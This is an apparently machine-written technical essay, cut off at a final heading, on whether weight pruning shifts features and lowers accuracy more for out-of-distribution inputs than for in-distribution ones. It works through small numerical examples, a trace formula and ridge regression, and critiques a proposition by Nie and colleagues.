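# Why weight pruning can harm out-of-distribution inputs more than in-distribution inputs

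## What pruning removes and what it means to harm an input

Weight pruning compresses a neural network by setting a large share of its adjustable numbers, called weights, to zero, usually the ones that were already close to zero. The pruned network needs less memory and, on suitable hardware, runs faster. Its accuracy on ordinary test examples often barely changes, but its behaviour on some inputs can change much more. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared image classifiers before and after pruning and found similar overall accuracy but sharply different behaviour on a small part of the data. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) found that pruned networks with good test accuracy could be much less robust to noisy or corrupted images. Whether to expect this in general, or only for some networks, inputs and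 measures, depends on exactly what pruning removes, which inputs count as unfamiliar, and what counts as harm.

### Weights, features and training

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, write the basic layer as

$$y = Wx + b$$

where $x$ is the input, $W$ a matrix of weights and $b$ a list of constants called biases. Each row of $W$ belongs to one neuron, which multiplies every input by its own weight and adds up the results. A fixed function then acts on each sum. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

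The numbers a hidden layer outputs are called the input's features, or its internal representation. In an image network, features from early layers tend to track edges and corners, and features from later layers tend to track whole objects. The final layer converts the last set of features into a score for each class, such as "cat" or "dog", and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

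Training sets the weights by reducing a loss function, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct answers. For each small batch of examples, the training algorithm computes the loss and its gradient (how the loss would change with each weight), then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights stay fixed after training ends. The trained network before pruning is called the dense network.

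### Magnitude pruning on twelve weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Take a layer with four inputs and three neurons, so twelve weights:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & -0.05 & 0.40 & 0.10 \\ -0.30 & 0.70 & 0.02 & -0.60 \\ 0.08 & -0.20 & 0.50 & 0.03 \end{pmatrix}$$

To prune half of them, sort all twelve by size and ignore the signs. The six smallest have sizes 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.20. Put zeros in their places and leave the rest alone:

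$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0 & 0.40 & 0 \\ -0.30 & 0.70 & 0 & -0.60 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.50 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Sparsity is the fraction of weights set to zero, here 50%. At 90% sparsity one weight in ten survives.

Suppose both layers receive the input (1, 1, 1, 1) and all biases are zero. The dense layer's sums are 1.35, −0.18 and 0.41, which ReLU turns into the features 1.35, 0 and 0.41. The pruned layer's sums are 1.30, −0.20 and 0.50, which become 1.30, 0 and 0.50. Pruning removed half the weights and changed the features by 0.05, 0 and 0.09.

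This is one-shot pruning, which removes weights once, after training, with no further training afterwards. Usage varies on whether further training is allowed. *Neural expressiveness for beyond importance model compression* (2025) calls its pruning one-shot whenever all the removal comes before any fine-tuning, so a network described as "one-shot" in the literature may well have been trained more after pruning.

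Gradual pruning removes weights in steps while training continues. In the version that Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, proposed, the algorithm sorts each layer's weights again at regular intervals and masks the smallest until the layer reaches the sparsity then due. The target follows a cubic curve,

$$s(p) = s_{\text{end}} - (s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{start}})\,(1 - p)^3$$

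where $p$ is the share of the pruning schedule already completed, running from 0 to 1, and the other two symbols are the sparsity at the start and at the end. With a start at zero and a final target of 90%, the network is already at 79% halfway through. The early steps cut deep, while plenty of redundant weights remain, and the late ones take little. Between cuts the surviving weights can adjust. When Zhu and Gupta took the image classifier InceptionV3 to 87.5% sparsity, its accuracy nearly collapsed at one point during the process and then recovered almost as fast with continued training. Liebenwein and colleagues used a related recipe, in which whole rounds of pruning and retraining alternate.

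The difference between one-shot and gradual pruning matters a lot for theory. One-shot pruning changes only weights that were already small, whereas gradual pruning also changes the surviving weights, sometimes by a lot. An argument based only on small weights going to zero therefore describes just part of what gradual pruning does.

Pruning can also remove whole neurons, filters (the small sliding windows of weights in image networks) or layers, which is called structured pruning. A common rule removes the neurons whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. In the matrix above those sums are 1.45, 1.62 and 0.81, so the rule would remove the third neuron, including its weight of 0.50, the fourth largest of the twelve. Structured pruning leaves a smaller matrix with no gaps, which ordinary hardware handles well. Removing scattered individual weights compresses the network further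 for the same accuracy, but Tasou and colleagues note that computations on the resulting matrix can be disappointingly slow. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity keeps exactly two weights in every group of four, a pattern that recent NVIDIA chips can accelerate. If it kept the two largest weights by magnitude in each row of the matrix, it would keep −0.20 but drop −0.30, because −0.30 shares its row with two weights of larger magnitude.

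Quantization compresses a network by storing each weight with fewer bits, for instance 8 instead of 32, without removing any weights. If 8-bit storage divides the range from −0.90 to 0.90 into 254 equal steps, rounding changes each weight in the example by at most about 0.004. Pruning changes −0.20 to 0 and leaves 0.90 unchanged. Engineers often combine the two methods, but findings about one are weak evidence about the other.

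### Why small weights came to seem dispensable

Part of the reason is that removing a weight changes a neuron's sum by the weight times its input, so if all the inputs are of similar size, the smallest weights contribute least. The method also needs no data and no computation beyond sorting, and it performed well on the usual tests. In Zhu and Gupta's experiments, InceptionV3 classified 78.1% of test images correctly as a dense network, 78.0% at 50% sparsity and 74.6% at 87.5%. Their largest language model for the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, improved slightly with four-fifths of its weights removed. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, fell from 78.45 to 77.52.

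The warning against equating small with unimportant is much older than these results. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), granted that small weights matter least "other things being equal" and then set out to measure the other things. They defined the saliency of a weight as the rise in training error that its deletion causes. Computing this by deleting every weight in turn would have taken far too long, so they approximated it. Once training has settled at a minimum, the error no longer has a slope, and what determines the cost of a small move is the curvature, meaning how steeply the error climbs on either side. If one also ignores interactions between weights and all higher-order terms, the saliency of weight $u_k$ is

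$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\, h_{kk}\, u_k^2$$

where $h_{kk}$ is the curvature of the error along that weight. A weight of 0.1 with curvature 50 has a saliency of 0.25. A weight of 0.5 with curvature 1 has a saliency of 0.125. The smaller weight costs twice as much to delete.

They tried this on a network of 2,578 free parameters that recognized handwritten zip-code digits. Deleting by saliency raised the error significantly less than deleting by magnitude. The formula's predictions were accurate for roughly the first 800 deletions and then began to fail, partly because interactions between the deleted weights had become too important to ignore.

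Hassibi and Stork argued in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* that "small weights can be necessary for low error". They tested a nine-weight network on the XOR problem, in which the correct output is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning deleted a weight that the network needed, and no amount of retraining restored a correct solution. In their analysis, ranking weights by magnitude amounts to assuming that the error surface curves equally in every direction, which was false in every problem they had examined.

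Both papers, though, computed how much deleting a weight raises the error on the training data. Deleting a low-saliency weight barely raises that error on average, but saliency doesn't measure the effect on inputs that are rare in the training set or absent from it.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same sources in the same proportions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution, and distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on. Discussions of pruning tend to group several kinds of unfamiliar input under these terms, and these kinds need to be distinguished.

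Long-tail examples are rare but still in-distribution. Most large datasets contain a few common kinds of example and many rare kinds, which make up the long tail. A photograph of a common dog breed from an odd angle may belong there. The network saw a few such examples during training.

Corrupted or shifted versions of known classes are OOD, but the correct label is still one the network can output. A blurred photograph of a dog, for example, should still be labeled "dog". Hendrycks and Dietterich built the ImageNet-C benchmark by adding noise, blur, fog and similar damage to the test photographs of ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. Hooker et al. and Liebenwein et al. both tested pruned networks on corruptions of this type.

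An input from an unseen class, such as a chest X-ray given to an animal classifier, has no correct label among the model's options. Accuracy is therefore undefined, but we can measure how far pruning moves the input's features or test whether a separate detector still recognises it as out-of-distribution.

An argument about one of these groups does not carry over to the others. One argument is that training devotes a few small weights to each rare kind of example, and that pruning removes those weights. This requires the rare examples to have been in the training set, so it may hold for the long tail but does not apply to X-rays. Another, geometric argument is that pruned weights multiply input components that are nearly always small in the training data and large elsewhere. This does not require any training on the unusual inputs, but it does not cover a rare dog whose pixels are statistically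 similar to those of other dogs. *Generated Images Are Easier to Forget* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses pruning to tell AI-generated pictures from photographs, describes generated images as "relatively rare or distribution-shifted samples". It cites findings about the long tail as support, then analyses the images as a shifted distribution. The method may work well, but evidence that the images behave like rare samples does not establish that they behave like shifted ones, or the reverse.

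### Four measures of harm

Feature shift is the distance between the dense and the pruned network's features for the same input. In the twelve-weight example, the squared distance is 0.05² + 0² + 0.09², or 0.0106. We can measure feature shift without knowing the correct answers, even for kinds of input the network has not seen.

A prediction has changed if the pruned network gives an image a different label than the dense network does. Hooker and colleagues built their study around such images, which they call Pruning Identified Exemplars. A change can introduce an error or correct one. If pruning introduces ten errors in a hundred predictions and corrects ten others, a fifth of the predictions have changed but accuracy is the same.

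Excess loss is the pruned network's loss on a group of inputs minus the dense network's loss on the same group. It can reflect changes in the network's output that leave the predicted label the same. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises by about 0.41 while the prediction stays correct.

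Most users care about the drop in accuracy, which is only loosely related to feature shift. Features can move far in a direction that doesn't affect the final layer's output, leaving every prediction unchanged, but even a slight move across the boundary between two classes can make a correct prediction wrong. A large feature shift therefore doesn't show that pruning has made the predictions worse.

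Whether pruning appears to harm unfamiliar inputs more can depend on how the change in accuracy is reported. Suppose pruning lowers accuracy from 80% to 72% on ordinary inputs and from 40% to 32% on unfamiliar ones. Both groups lose 8 percentage points, so the absolute drop is the same. In relative terms, the ordinary inputs lose 10% of their accuracy and the unfamiliar ones lose 20%, which suggests that pruning hurts the unfamiliar inputs twice as much. But the error rate rises by 40% on the ordinary inputs (from 20% to 28%) and by only 13% on the unfamiliar ones (from 60% to 68%), which suggests that pruning hurts the ordinary inputs more.

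The table shows the invented case alongside three results that Hooker and colleagues report for ImageNet classifiers at 90% sparsity. The last three columns are calculated from the accuracies.

| Inputs | Dense accuracy | Pruned accuracy | Points lost | Relative loss of accuracy | Relative rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, ordinary | 80% | 72% | 8 | 10% | 40% |
| Invented, unfamiliar | 40% | 32% | 8 | 20% | 13% |
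| ImageNet, clean | 76.68% | 72.60% | 4.08 | 5.3% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet-C, frosted-glass blur | 40.89% | 36.87% | 4.02 | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| ImageNet-C, impulse noise | 42.23% | 25.29% | 16.94 | 40.1% | 29.3% |

With frosted-glass blur, pruning harmed the corrupted images more than, as much as or less than the clean ones, depending on the measure. With impulse noise, it harmed the corrupted images more by every measure. A difference that holds across all the measures is much better evidence than one that appears only after dividing by a low starting accuracy.

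### The claim to be examined

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the features that the dense network, with weights $\theta$, computes from an input $x$, and $\theta'$ for the weights after pruning. Nie and colleagues define the effect of pruning on a distribution $D$ as the mean squared feature shift,

$$\Delta(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\, \lVert f(x;\theta') - f(x;\theta) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

which is the squared distance between the two sets of features, averaged over inputs from $D$. The claim is that, for a given pruning,

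$$\Delta(D_{\text{OOD}}) > \Delta(D_{\text{in}})$$

The inequality applies to one network, one layer, one pruning method at one sparsity, and one pair of distributions, and it may flip if any of these changes. It also compares averages, so it can hold even if pruning hardly changes the features of many individual OOD inputs.

Scale matters here too, as it does with accuracy. If the features of OOD inputs are twice as long as those of ordinary inputs, and pruning shifts both by 5% of their length, the squared shift is four times as large for the OOD inputs. Nie and colleagues state their theory in squared distances, but their detector compares the two sets of features by cosine similarity, which depends on direction and ignores length. A result in one measure may therefore not hold in the other.

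The stronger claim is that pruning also lowers accuracy more on OOD inputs than on in-distribution ones. This claim applies only to inputs that have correct answers, and it does not follow from the inequality above. It must also specify whether the loss is relative or in percentage points. Hooker and colleagues tested their classifiers on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its creators selected because classifiers get them wrong. The dense networks scored 0.89% and the networks at 90% sparsity scored 0.36%, a relative loss of about 60%. The absolute loss was 0.53 percentage points, compared with 4.08 on the clean test set, but it could not have exceeded 0.89 because the dense networks' accuracy was already that low.

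## One layer: how a small weight can matter little on common inputs and much on others

Pruning a single layer changes its weight matrix from $W$ to $W'$. Let $D = W' - W$ (unrelated to the distributions $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{OOD}}$). Each entry of $D$ is zero where the weight survived and minus the old weight where pruning removed it. For an input $x$, the layer's sums change from $Wx + b$ to $W'x + b$, so they shift by exactly $Dx$.

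### The trace formula

Squaring the length of $Dx$ and averaging over a distribution of inputs gives

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Dx \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(D S D^\top), \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $S$ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. The diagonal of $S$ holds the mean square of each input, and the other entries hold the average products of pairs of inputs. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, derive the formula in this form to study how pruning a language model affects tools for interpreting it. The idea is older. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (2017) defined the pruning error of a layer as the mean squared change in its output over the training data, keeping the layer's input as it was in the dense network.

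If the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero, each removed weight increases the mean squared shift in the layer's output by the weight's square times its input's mean square. For the twelve-weight matrix pruned to 50% sparsity, the mean squared shift is 0.018 when the second input has a mean square of 0.01 and the other three have a mean square of 1. On a different distribution, where the second input has a mean square of 4, removing the same six weights produces a mean squared shift of 0.188, about ten times as large.

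The formula applies to the sums before ReLU. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the shift in the features is never larger than the shift in the sums. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the squared shift is 0.0110 before ReLU and 0.0106 after it, because the second neuron's sum is negative both with and without pruning, and ReLU outputs zero in both cases.

Subtracting the formula for one distribution from the formula for the other gives the exact condition for the asymmetry in this layer:

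$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(D\,(S_{\text{OOD}} - S_{\text{in}})\,D^\top\right) > 0$$

The expression does not include how rare or strange an input is. If $S_{\text{OOD}}$ is larger than $S_{\text{in}}$ in some directions and smaller in others, removing some weights will produce the asymmetry and removing others will produce its opposite. An argument for the asymmetry therefore has to explain why magnitude pruning would change the layer mostly in directions where unfamiliar inputs are larger.

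Gupte and colleagues rewrite the shift in a way that helps here. Any second-moment matrix has a set of perpendicular directions $v_i$, its eigenvectors, along which the inputs have mean squares $\lambda_i$ and are uncorrelated. In these terms

$$\Delta = \sum_i \lambda_i \lVert D v_i \rVert^2$$

so a large change to the weights costs little if it lies along a direction in which the inputs hardly vary. Magnitude pruning minimises the sum of the squared removed weights, and Gupte and colleagues point out that this amounts to minimising the shift only when $S$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, that is, when the inputs are equally large in every direction and uncorrelated. (Other pruning methods, common for language models, try to minimise the shift itself on a sample of inputs.) A direction with a tiny $\lambda_i$ on the training data can hide a large $\lVert D v_i \rVert$, and an unfamiliar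 input along that direction will bring it out.

### Why training makes weights small where inputs vary little

Ridge regression is a simple example of the link between small weights and inputs that vary little in the training data. It fits a linear model by minimising the mean squared error plus a penalty of $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared weights. Neural-network training often includes a similar penalty, called weight decay.

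Suppose the correct output is $y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, and the two inputs are independent with mean zero and variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The problem then splits into two separate ones. Each weight minimises

$$\sigma_j^2(\beta_j - w_j)^2 + \alpha w_j^2$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2\,\beta_j}{\sigma_j^2 + \alpha}$$

When an input barely varies, a wrong weight on it reduces accuracy very little, but the penalty on that weight is as high as on any other. The best compromise is therefore a weight close to zero, even if the correct answer depends on that input as much as on any other.

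If both true coefficients are 1, the penalty is 0.1, and the input variances are 1 and 0.01, the fitted weights are 0.909 and 0.091. Magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity removes the second weight. The mean squared change in the output is 0.091² times the variance of the second input, or about 0.00008 on the training distribution. When the second input has variance 1, it is 0.0083, exactly 100 times as large.

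Pruning affects the loss less than that ratio suggests. The dense model was already wrong on the unfamiliar inputs because it used a coefficient of 0.091 where the correct one is 1. Its mean squared error there was about 0.83, which is most of the 1.01 it reaches after pruning. On the training distribution, pruning raises the error from 0.0165 to 0.0183. The absolute increase is therefore a hundred times larger on the unfamiliar inputs (0.17 against 0.0017), but the relative increase is only about twice as large (21% against 10.5%).

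Excess loss can also be negative even when pruning shifts the features. Suppose the second coordinate is irrelevant to the correct answer on the unfamiliar inputs, perhaps because it was a coincidental cue in the training data. Pruning then shifts the features by as much as before but halves the error on those inputs, from 0.0165 for the dense model to 0.0083 for the pruned model.

A small weight doesn't reliably indicate an input with low variance in training. If the second input has variance 1 in training and a true coefficient of 0.1, its weight is again 0.091. Removing that weight produces the same squared shift, 0.0083, on the training inputs as on new inputs with variance 1. If instead the training variance is 0.01 and the true coefficient is 20, the weight is 1.82, and magnitude pruning removes the weight on the *other* input. A weight's magnitude depends on both the input's variance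 and its true coefficient, so ranking weights by magnitude doesn't separate the two.

Without a penalty ($\alpha = 0$), both weights in the main example reach 1 with enough training, so neither is a better candidate for removal. Stopping training early can have a similar effect to a penalty. If gradient descent starts from zero and stops when the first weight reaches 0.909, the second weight has only reached about 0.024, because the gradient for a quiet input is small.

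### How pruning can create a response where there was none

In the ridge example pruning removes a response that was already too weak. It can also do the reverse. Take one neuron and one training input, (1, 0.2), for which the output should be 1. Infinitely many weight vectors fit. The one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution, is

$$w = \frac{(1,\ 0.2)}{1^2 + 0.2^2} = (0.962,\ 0.192)$$

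and gradient descent from zero arrives at it, because every update is a multiple of that single input.

The input (−0.2, 1) is as long as the training input but perpendicular to it. The dense neuron multiplies −0.2 by 0.962 and 1 by 0.192. The products, −0.192 and 0.192, cancel, so the output is zero. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, which leaves only the −0.192 product.

| Input | Dense output | Pruned output | Size of shift |
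|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2), the training input | 1 | 0.962 | 0.038 |
| (−0.2, 1) | 0 | −0.192 | 0.192 |
| (1, 0) | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0 |

The shift on the perpendicular input is five times as large as on the training input, or 25 times as large when squared. If the correct output for the perpendicular input is zero, pruning has caused the entire error, which makes this case more worrying than the ridge example.

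Regularised training tends to set up cancellations of this kind. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) considers training inputs that all satisfy an exact linear relation, such as the second coordinate always being a fifth of the first. It proves that training with a penalty on squared weights leaves the first layer unresponsive to departures from that relation. In experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the first-layer weights along the lowest-variance directions of the data came out close to zero, and the network was very robust to noise along those directions.

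But that robustness depends on combinations of weights, and magnitude pruning deletes weights one at a time. A combination can be zero even when none of its weights is, as with the weights (0.962, 0.192), and deleting one of them makes the combination nonzero again. Izmailov and colleagues showed that these cancellations exist, but they did not prune their networks, so they did not test how badly pruning disturbs the cancellations. In a wide layer, hundreds of small deletions may partly offset one another.

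The last row of the table shows that pruning does not shift the output more for every out-of-distribution (OOD) input than for the training input. The input (1, 0) is OOD because it violates the relation in the training data, but its output does not change, because pruning deleted only the weight on the second coordinate, which is zero here. In general, pruning shifts the output for an input $(a, b)$ by $0.192|b|$. Among inputs of the same length as the training input, those pointing within about 11 degrees of the first axis, an eighth of all directions in the plane, have a smaller output shift than the training input. An input of that length in a random direction would therefore probably have a larger shift, but the directions of real OOD inputs aren't random.

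### Where real out-of-distribution inputs point

Some of the best evidence comes from *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021), a paper on detecting OOD inputs. Sun and Li examined the last layer of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each unit feeding the "airplane" score, they multiplied the unit's activation by its weight to get its contribution. Only some of the units contributed much on CIFAR-10 airplanes. On photographs of house numbers, a sizeable share of the units that normally contributed little made contributions that varied widely. Deleting the weights on those units would change the "airplane" score far more for house numbers than for airplanes.

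Sun and Li deliberately deleted such weights, which made OOD inputs easier to detect. In their analysis, if the contributions are independent, removing a set of units lowers the variance of the score by the sum of those units' variances. A large shift on OOD inputs was therefore useful here, because the deletion removed mostly noise. They ranked weights by average contribution rather than magnitude, so a large negative weight can be among the first removed, whereas magnitude pruning would keep it. The experiment supports the premise that unfamiliar inputs activate normally quiet units, but it doesn't establish that those units have small weights.

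Two other studies are consistent with this. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split a classifier's activations into a part that strongly affects the output and a part that barely does. When the distribution shift was large, the part with little effect separated OOD from in-distribution inputs better than the whole activation did. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) similarly argues that signs of a shift often lie in low-variance directions, where the much greater variance of the main directions masks them.

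A small component can make OOD inputs easy to detect while adding almost nothing to the shift caused by pruning, because the trace formula depends on the component's absolute size. Suppose the mean square along some direction rises from 0.0001 on in-distribution inputs to 0.01 on OOD inputs. A detector calibrated to the normal variation would easily pick up this hundredfold rise. But if pruning removed a weight of 0.1 along that direction, the squared shift would grow by only about 0.0001.

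### How large the activations are

The shift is also proportional to the length of the input, since an input of length $r$ in the direction $u$ has a squared shift of $r^2 \lVert Du \rVert^2$. If the input (−0.2, 1) were a fifth as long, its shift would be 0.038, the same as for the training input. If it were even shorter, the training input would have the larger shift.

Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, proved an upper bound on how much pruning changes a network's output. The bound grows with the input's length, but the output for a long input need not change much. For a single layer, the bound is the input's length times the largest factor by which $D$ can stretch any vector. For (1, 0) in the minimum-norm example, the bound is 0.192, but the output does not change.

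Inside a network, OOD inputs often produce smaller activations than training inputs do, which works against the asymmetry. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) measured the size of each layer's response to rotated digits and noisy photographs. In the later layers, the response shrank consistently as the inputs moved further from the training data. They attribute this to trained weight matrices responding mainly to a small set of directions that training inputs occupy. The features of OOD inputs overlap less with those directions, so each layer passes on less of them. They also proved, for an idealised class of deep networks without biases, that the final output stays large only if OOD features overlap with one particular direction in each layer.

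The minimum-norm example is a small case of the same filtering. The dense neuron suppresses (−0.2, 1) entirely, and pruning lets some of it through. So pruning might undo part of the shrinkage that would otherwise protect OOD inputs in later layers. Kang and colleagues studied only dense networks, so we can't tell from their measurements how large this effect is.

OOD inputs do not always have smaller feature norms (the norm is the length of the feature vector). Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 ImageNet models and found that norms can vary strongly between classes, within a class and from model to model. They dispute an earlier claim that OOD inputs typically have smaller norms, arguing that it rested mostly on simple, heavily trained networks. Black or single-colour images do often produce small norms. The pattern can also differ between layers. Yu, Shin and colleagues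 (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, observed that in a ResNet18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, OOD images gave large norms in the last block of layers and small norms in the block just before it.

Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, can make OOD activations larger. After training, it subtracts each unit's training mean and divides by its training standard deviation, even when an OOD input's statistics differ. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) identifies this mismatch as one reason OOD images can produce abnormally high activations.

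The mismatch also changes the ridge example considerably. The second input had a training variance of 0.01. Dividing the input by its standard deviation of 0.1 gives it a variance of 1 in training and 100 on the unfamiliar inputs, and its true coefficient becomes 0.1. Ridge regression with the same penalty again returns weights of 0.909 and 0.091, and pruning again removes the second.

| Inputs to the layer | Distribution | Mean squared shift | Dense error | Pruned error |
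|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Training | 0.0001 | 0.0165 | 0.0183 |
| Raw | Unfamiliar | 0.0083 | 0.8347 | 1.0083 |
| Normalised | Training | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0183 |
| Normalised | Unfamiliar | 0.8264 | 0.0165 | 1.0083 |

The squared shift is a hundred times larger on the unfamiliar inputs whether the penalty acted on raw or normalised inputs. But the dense model was already wrong on the unfamiliar inputs only if the penalty acted on raw inputs. With normalised inputs, the dense model is nearly right on them, and pruning causes almost all of the final error.

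In a layer without biases, the size of the input activations doesn't affect the cosine similarity between the dense and pruned outputs, because halving the input halves both outputs.

### Weights that training never moved

Some weights are small for reasons unrelated to the data. In MNIST, the pixels near the edge of the image are zero in every training example. Izmailov and colleagues call them dead pixels. A first-layer weight on a dead pixel multiplies zero throughout training, so it never affects the training loss or receives a gradient from it.

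With a penalty, such a weight decays towards zero, in line with the ridge formula at zero variance, leaving pruning almost nothing to remove. Without one, Izmailov and colleagues note, the weight stays at its random initial value, so magnitude pruning removes it only if that value happens to be small.

If the leftover weight is 0.05, removing it leaves the layer's output unchanged on every training example but shifts it on a test image with a bright edge pixel by 0.05 times that pixel's value. Yet the weight carried no information about the task, and the layer probably works better without it. Izmailov and colleagues found that random weights of this kind can do harm. Their Bayesian networks, which drew weights along unvisited directions at random, lost far more accuracy than the regularised network under noise in those directions.

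Convolutional layers slide filters across the image and reuse the same weights at every position, so no weight applies only to an edge pixel. The same reasoning then applies to small patches of the image, with $S$ as the second-moment matrix of those patches.

### Noise, negatives and low contrast

For a few simple distribution shifts, the condition on $S_{\text{OOD}} - S_{\text{in}}$ settles the matter for the first layer whatever weights pruning removes.

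Adding independent noise with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ to every input turns $S$ into $S + \tau^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This raises the mean squared shift by $\tau^2$ times the sum of the squared removed weights. In the twelve-weight layer that sum is 0.060, so noise of variance 1 adds 0.060. The mean squared shift is therefore always larger on the noisy inputs, though not necessarily much larger. Magnitude pruning minimizes the sum of squared removed weights at a given sparsity.

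If pixel values are centred so that a negative is the original photograph times −1, turning photographs into negatives leaves the difference at exactly zero. Every product of two inputs stays the same, so $S$ does too. A classifier may well do badly on negatives, but pruning shifts its first-layer sums by the same average amount as on ordinary photographs.

Pruning a weight shifts the layer's output less on low-contrast images than on the originals. If each centred pixel value is halved, the squared shift falls to a quarter. Blur also reduces the shift when it weakens fine detail and adds nothing new.

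These cases roughly match the results of Hooker and colleagues, who found that pruning lowered accuracy by far more percentage points under impulse noise than under frosted-glass blur. The match is weak evidence because their figures are accuracies of whole networks, and Kang and colleagues found that noise can enlarge a network's input and still shrink the activations in its later layers.

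## The whole network: sensitivity along the pruning direction, and tests that measure feature shift

The one-layer formula gives the change in that layer's sums. In a deep network, later layers can amplify, shrink or cancel this change before it reaches the final features. We can estimate the resulting change in those features with the Jacobian $J(x)$, a matrix with one row per feature and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which a feature changes as a weight changes, for the input $x$.

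Let $\delta = \theta - \theta'$, the list of removed weights, with a zero for every weight that survived. If $\delta$ is small enough,

$$f(x;\theta') - f(x;\theta) \approx -J(x)\,\delta$$

The directional sensitivity of a distribution $D$ is the mean squared length of this approximate shift:

$$S_D(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,\lVert J(x)\,\delta \rVert^2\,\right]$$

$S_D(\delta)$ depends on the particular $\delta$, so the same inputs can be sensitive to one pruning and insensitive to another. For a single layer without ReLU, the approximation is exact and the trace formula gives $S_D(\delta)$.

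Each entry of the Jacobian is a product of two numbers: the activation that the weight multiplies, and the rate at which the feature responds to the neuron's sum. Suppose pruning removes a weight of 0.1 that multiplies an activation of 0.5, and the feature responds at a rate of 2. The feature moves by 0.1. If an unfamiliar input halves the activation but raises the response rate to 8, the feature moves by 0.2. Kang and colleagues observed smaller activations on OOD inputs in later layers, but smaller activations don't rule out a larger feature shift.

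### A proposition and its main assumption

Nie and colleagues use this approximation to analyse when pruning affects AI-generated images more than photographs. Their definition of pruning is one-shot magnitude pruning with a fixed threshold. They treat photographs as the reference distribution and generated images as a shifted one. They then assume that for some positive number $\omega$,

$$S_{\text{gen}}(\delta) - S_{\text{nat}}(\delta) \ \ge\ \omega \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

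where $\lVert \delta \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared removed weights. They also require the features to vary smoothly with the weights near $\theta$, with bounded second derivatives. Their proposition is that there is then a constant $C$ for which

$$\Delta(D_{\text{gen}}) - \Delta(D_{\text{nat}}) \ \ge\ \omega \lVert \delta \rVert^2 - C \lVert \delta \rVert^3$$

If $\omega$ is greater than $C\lVert\delta\rVert$, the right-hand side is positive and pruning shifts the features of generated images more.

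In the proof, the error in the linear approximation is at most a constant times $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. Squaring the shift gives the directional sensitivity plus terms of order $\lVert\delta\rVert^3$ or smaller, so $\Delta(D)$ and $S_D(\delta)$ differ by at most a constant times $\lVert\delta\rVert^3$. Nie and colleagues then take the lowest $\Delta(D)$ this bound allows for generated images and subtract the highest it allows for photographs.

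The assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion. $S_D(\delta)$ is the linear approximation to $\Delta(D)$, so assuming a gap in $S_D(\delta)$ means assuming a gap in $\Delta(D)$, up to an approximation error. The proof adds a guarantee that this error can't reverse the gap when $\delta$ is short enough. It doesn't use the fact that the removed weights were small, or anything about how the network was trained or about generated images. If photographs were the more sensitive group, the same proof would show that pruning shifts photographs more. Nie and colleagues fairly present the result as a condition under which pruning can amplify the difference.

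The argument therefore depends on the evidence for the assumption. The paper cites the earlier finding that compression affects rare examples more, and suggests that weights with little importance for photographs may still support fragile features of generated images. It also cites the larger feature shift observed after pruning, but this support is circular because the proposition was supposed to explain that shift.

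The two sensitivities could be estimated directly, with little compute and without fully pruning the network. Multiplying the removed weights by 0.99 instead of 0, and dividing the resulting change in the features by 0.01, gives a close estimate of $J(x)\delta$ up to its sign. Averaging this estimate's squared length over each set of images gives the sensitivity for that set. Nie and colleagues don't report these values, or estimates of $\omega$ and $C$.

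They also give a version for the loss, which further requires the difference in curvature along $\delta$ to outweigh any difference in slope. The dense network may not be at a minimum of the loss on a shifted distribution, so removing weights can change the loss through its slope as well as its curvature.

### Where the linear approximation fails

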